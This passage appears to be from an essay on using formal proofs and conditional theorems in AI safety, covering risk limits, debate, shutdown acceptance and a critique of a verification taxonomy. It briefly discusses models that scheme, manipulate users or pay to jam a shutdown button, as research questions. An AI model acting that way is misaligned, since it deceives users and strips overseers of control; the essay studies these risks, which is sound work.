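Here the procedure produces only a parameter, t, and theorems about whether different choices of t fit together. Suppose a government allows 500 deployments of advanced AI systems, lets each carry a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and promises that the total will stay below 1%. If the risks are independent and every company uses its full allowance, the total is

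1 − 0.9999^500,

or about 4.9%. A prover can show that the rules allow the government to break its promise. The government could permit only 100 deployments, lower each allowance to one in 50,000, or tell the public to expect a risk of 5%. Each repair is consistent, and they fall on different people.

In economics, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a more general consistency result. Anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few conditions acts as if she were maximising her average utility on some scale. Given some of her choices, a prover could derive others. But the conditions don't restrict which outcomes rank highly on the scale, so a person who would risk civilisation for a slightly better phone can satisfy them all.

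The same parameter appears in the debate safety case, where the developer has to say which outcomes are unacceptable before anyone can work out how small ε must be.

| Question | Theorem | Main premises | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does debate favour true answers? | honest debaters win, or correct answers are an equilibrium | stable arguments; debaters who can answer their own subclaims; training that reaches equilibrium | whether people judge well |
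| Can a useful agent accept shutdown? | an agent with preferences only between runs of equal length won't pay to jam the button | training gives the agent these preferences | what counts as shutdown |
| Will an assistant manipulate users? | it gains nothing by changing their future tastes | the reward ignores those tastes | whether what it still does is manipulation |
| Will a model scheme? | its chance of scheming after a test, given s and m | s and m | nearly the whole question |
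| How much risk is acceptable? | some sets of limits conflict | none about AI | the choice of t |

### Sorting terms instead of questions

An older classification, from discussions of formal verification, is based on whether people will ever write down what a safe AI system is. Safety is formally specifiable if they will write down a definition and find a version of it that a computer can use, informally specifiable if they will write one down in mathematics or philosophy but never find a version a computer can use, and nonspecifiable if they will never write one down. On this view, formal verification can help only if safety is formally specifiable, and hardly anyone expects it to be.

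This sorting wrongly treats safety as one thing that must be specified completely or not at all. Nobody has specified good human judgement, and perhaps nobody ever will, yet Lean has checked a theorem about debate that relies on it. The theorem requires only that people answer questions as they arise. The sorting works better for single terms. In the caffeine example, the same instructions include a statistical analysis, which can be formally specified, and the term "clear methodological flaw", which may never be.

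The classification is hard to apply now because it depends on what people will someday manage to write. The line between its first two categories may reflect only the state of the tools, as with the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which mathematicians could state long before anyone could state it in Lean.

The four obstacles (normative content, open texture, unbuilt systems and unknown adversaries) overlap. For example, "Will this model scheme?" may be about a system nobody has built, "scheme" has unclear cases, and the model may be the adversary. The overlap doesn't prevent a reduction as long as each term has its own place in the theorem.

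More seriously, the four don't cover everything. Mechanistic anomaly detection isn't about values or attackers, and researchers could study it in small networks that already exist. It is difficult because nobody has found the right concept. UK AISI puts honesty on a similar list. Debate rewards correct answers, but an honest system can be mistaken, and a formal definition of honesty might allow weaker premises about stability. Leaving "honest" as an uninterpreted predicate would not allow this, because the proof would need to use the word's meaning.

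In the online discussion of the agenda, one reader argued that some notions are too large to formalize before using them. His example was systematic human error, since every error looks systematic in a detailed enough description of a person. A member of the team answered that a protocol could assume people are wrong about some unknown small fraction of questions, and report uncertainty whenever errors on those questions could change the result. This treats human error much like an adversary class. It requires a limit on how many errors there are but no description of them, though the limit is still a substantial assumption about people.

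### Who judges the remainder

In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith asks how people can tell good research from bad. They can check some of it by experiment and some by formal methods, such as mathematical proof. They can evaluate the rest, which he calls conceptual research, only by thinking and arguing about it. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. He thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating this kind of work, because disagreements about it last so long.

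A conditional theorem makes part of a question checkable by formal methods. Ideally, experimenters then test its premises. This works quite well for debate and shutdown, since psychologists can measure how often judges are wrong, and engineers can train larger agents and see what they do with a shutdown button. But somebody still has to argue that the results will hold for more capable systems, and conclusions about scheming depend mostly on that argument.

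Whether a guilt trip counts as manipulation is mostly a matter for argument, and users have as much standing to argue it as philosophers do. The choice of the limit t, by contrast, isn't a research question. Experts can explain the drawbacks of a given limit and whom it would protect, but the people who would bear the risk have a claim to be consulted, and knowing more about neural networks doesn't entitle anyone to more say in the decision.

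Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will first automate the research that people can check by experiment, and that this will help with the rest. For example, automated researchers could run thousands of trials to find out when debate helps people judge conceptual questions. He also notes that any safety case is partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Debate might eventually help people do that. But the plan that Buhl and colleagues describe excludes questions that involve value judgements, so debate would not help people choose t under that plan.
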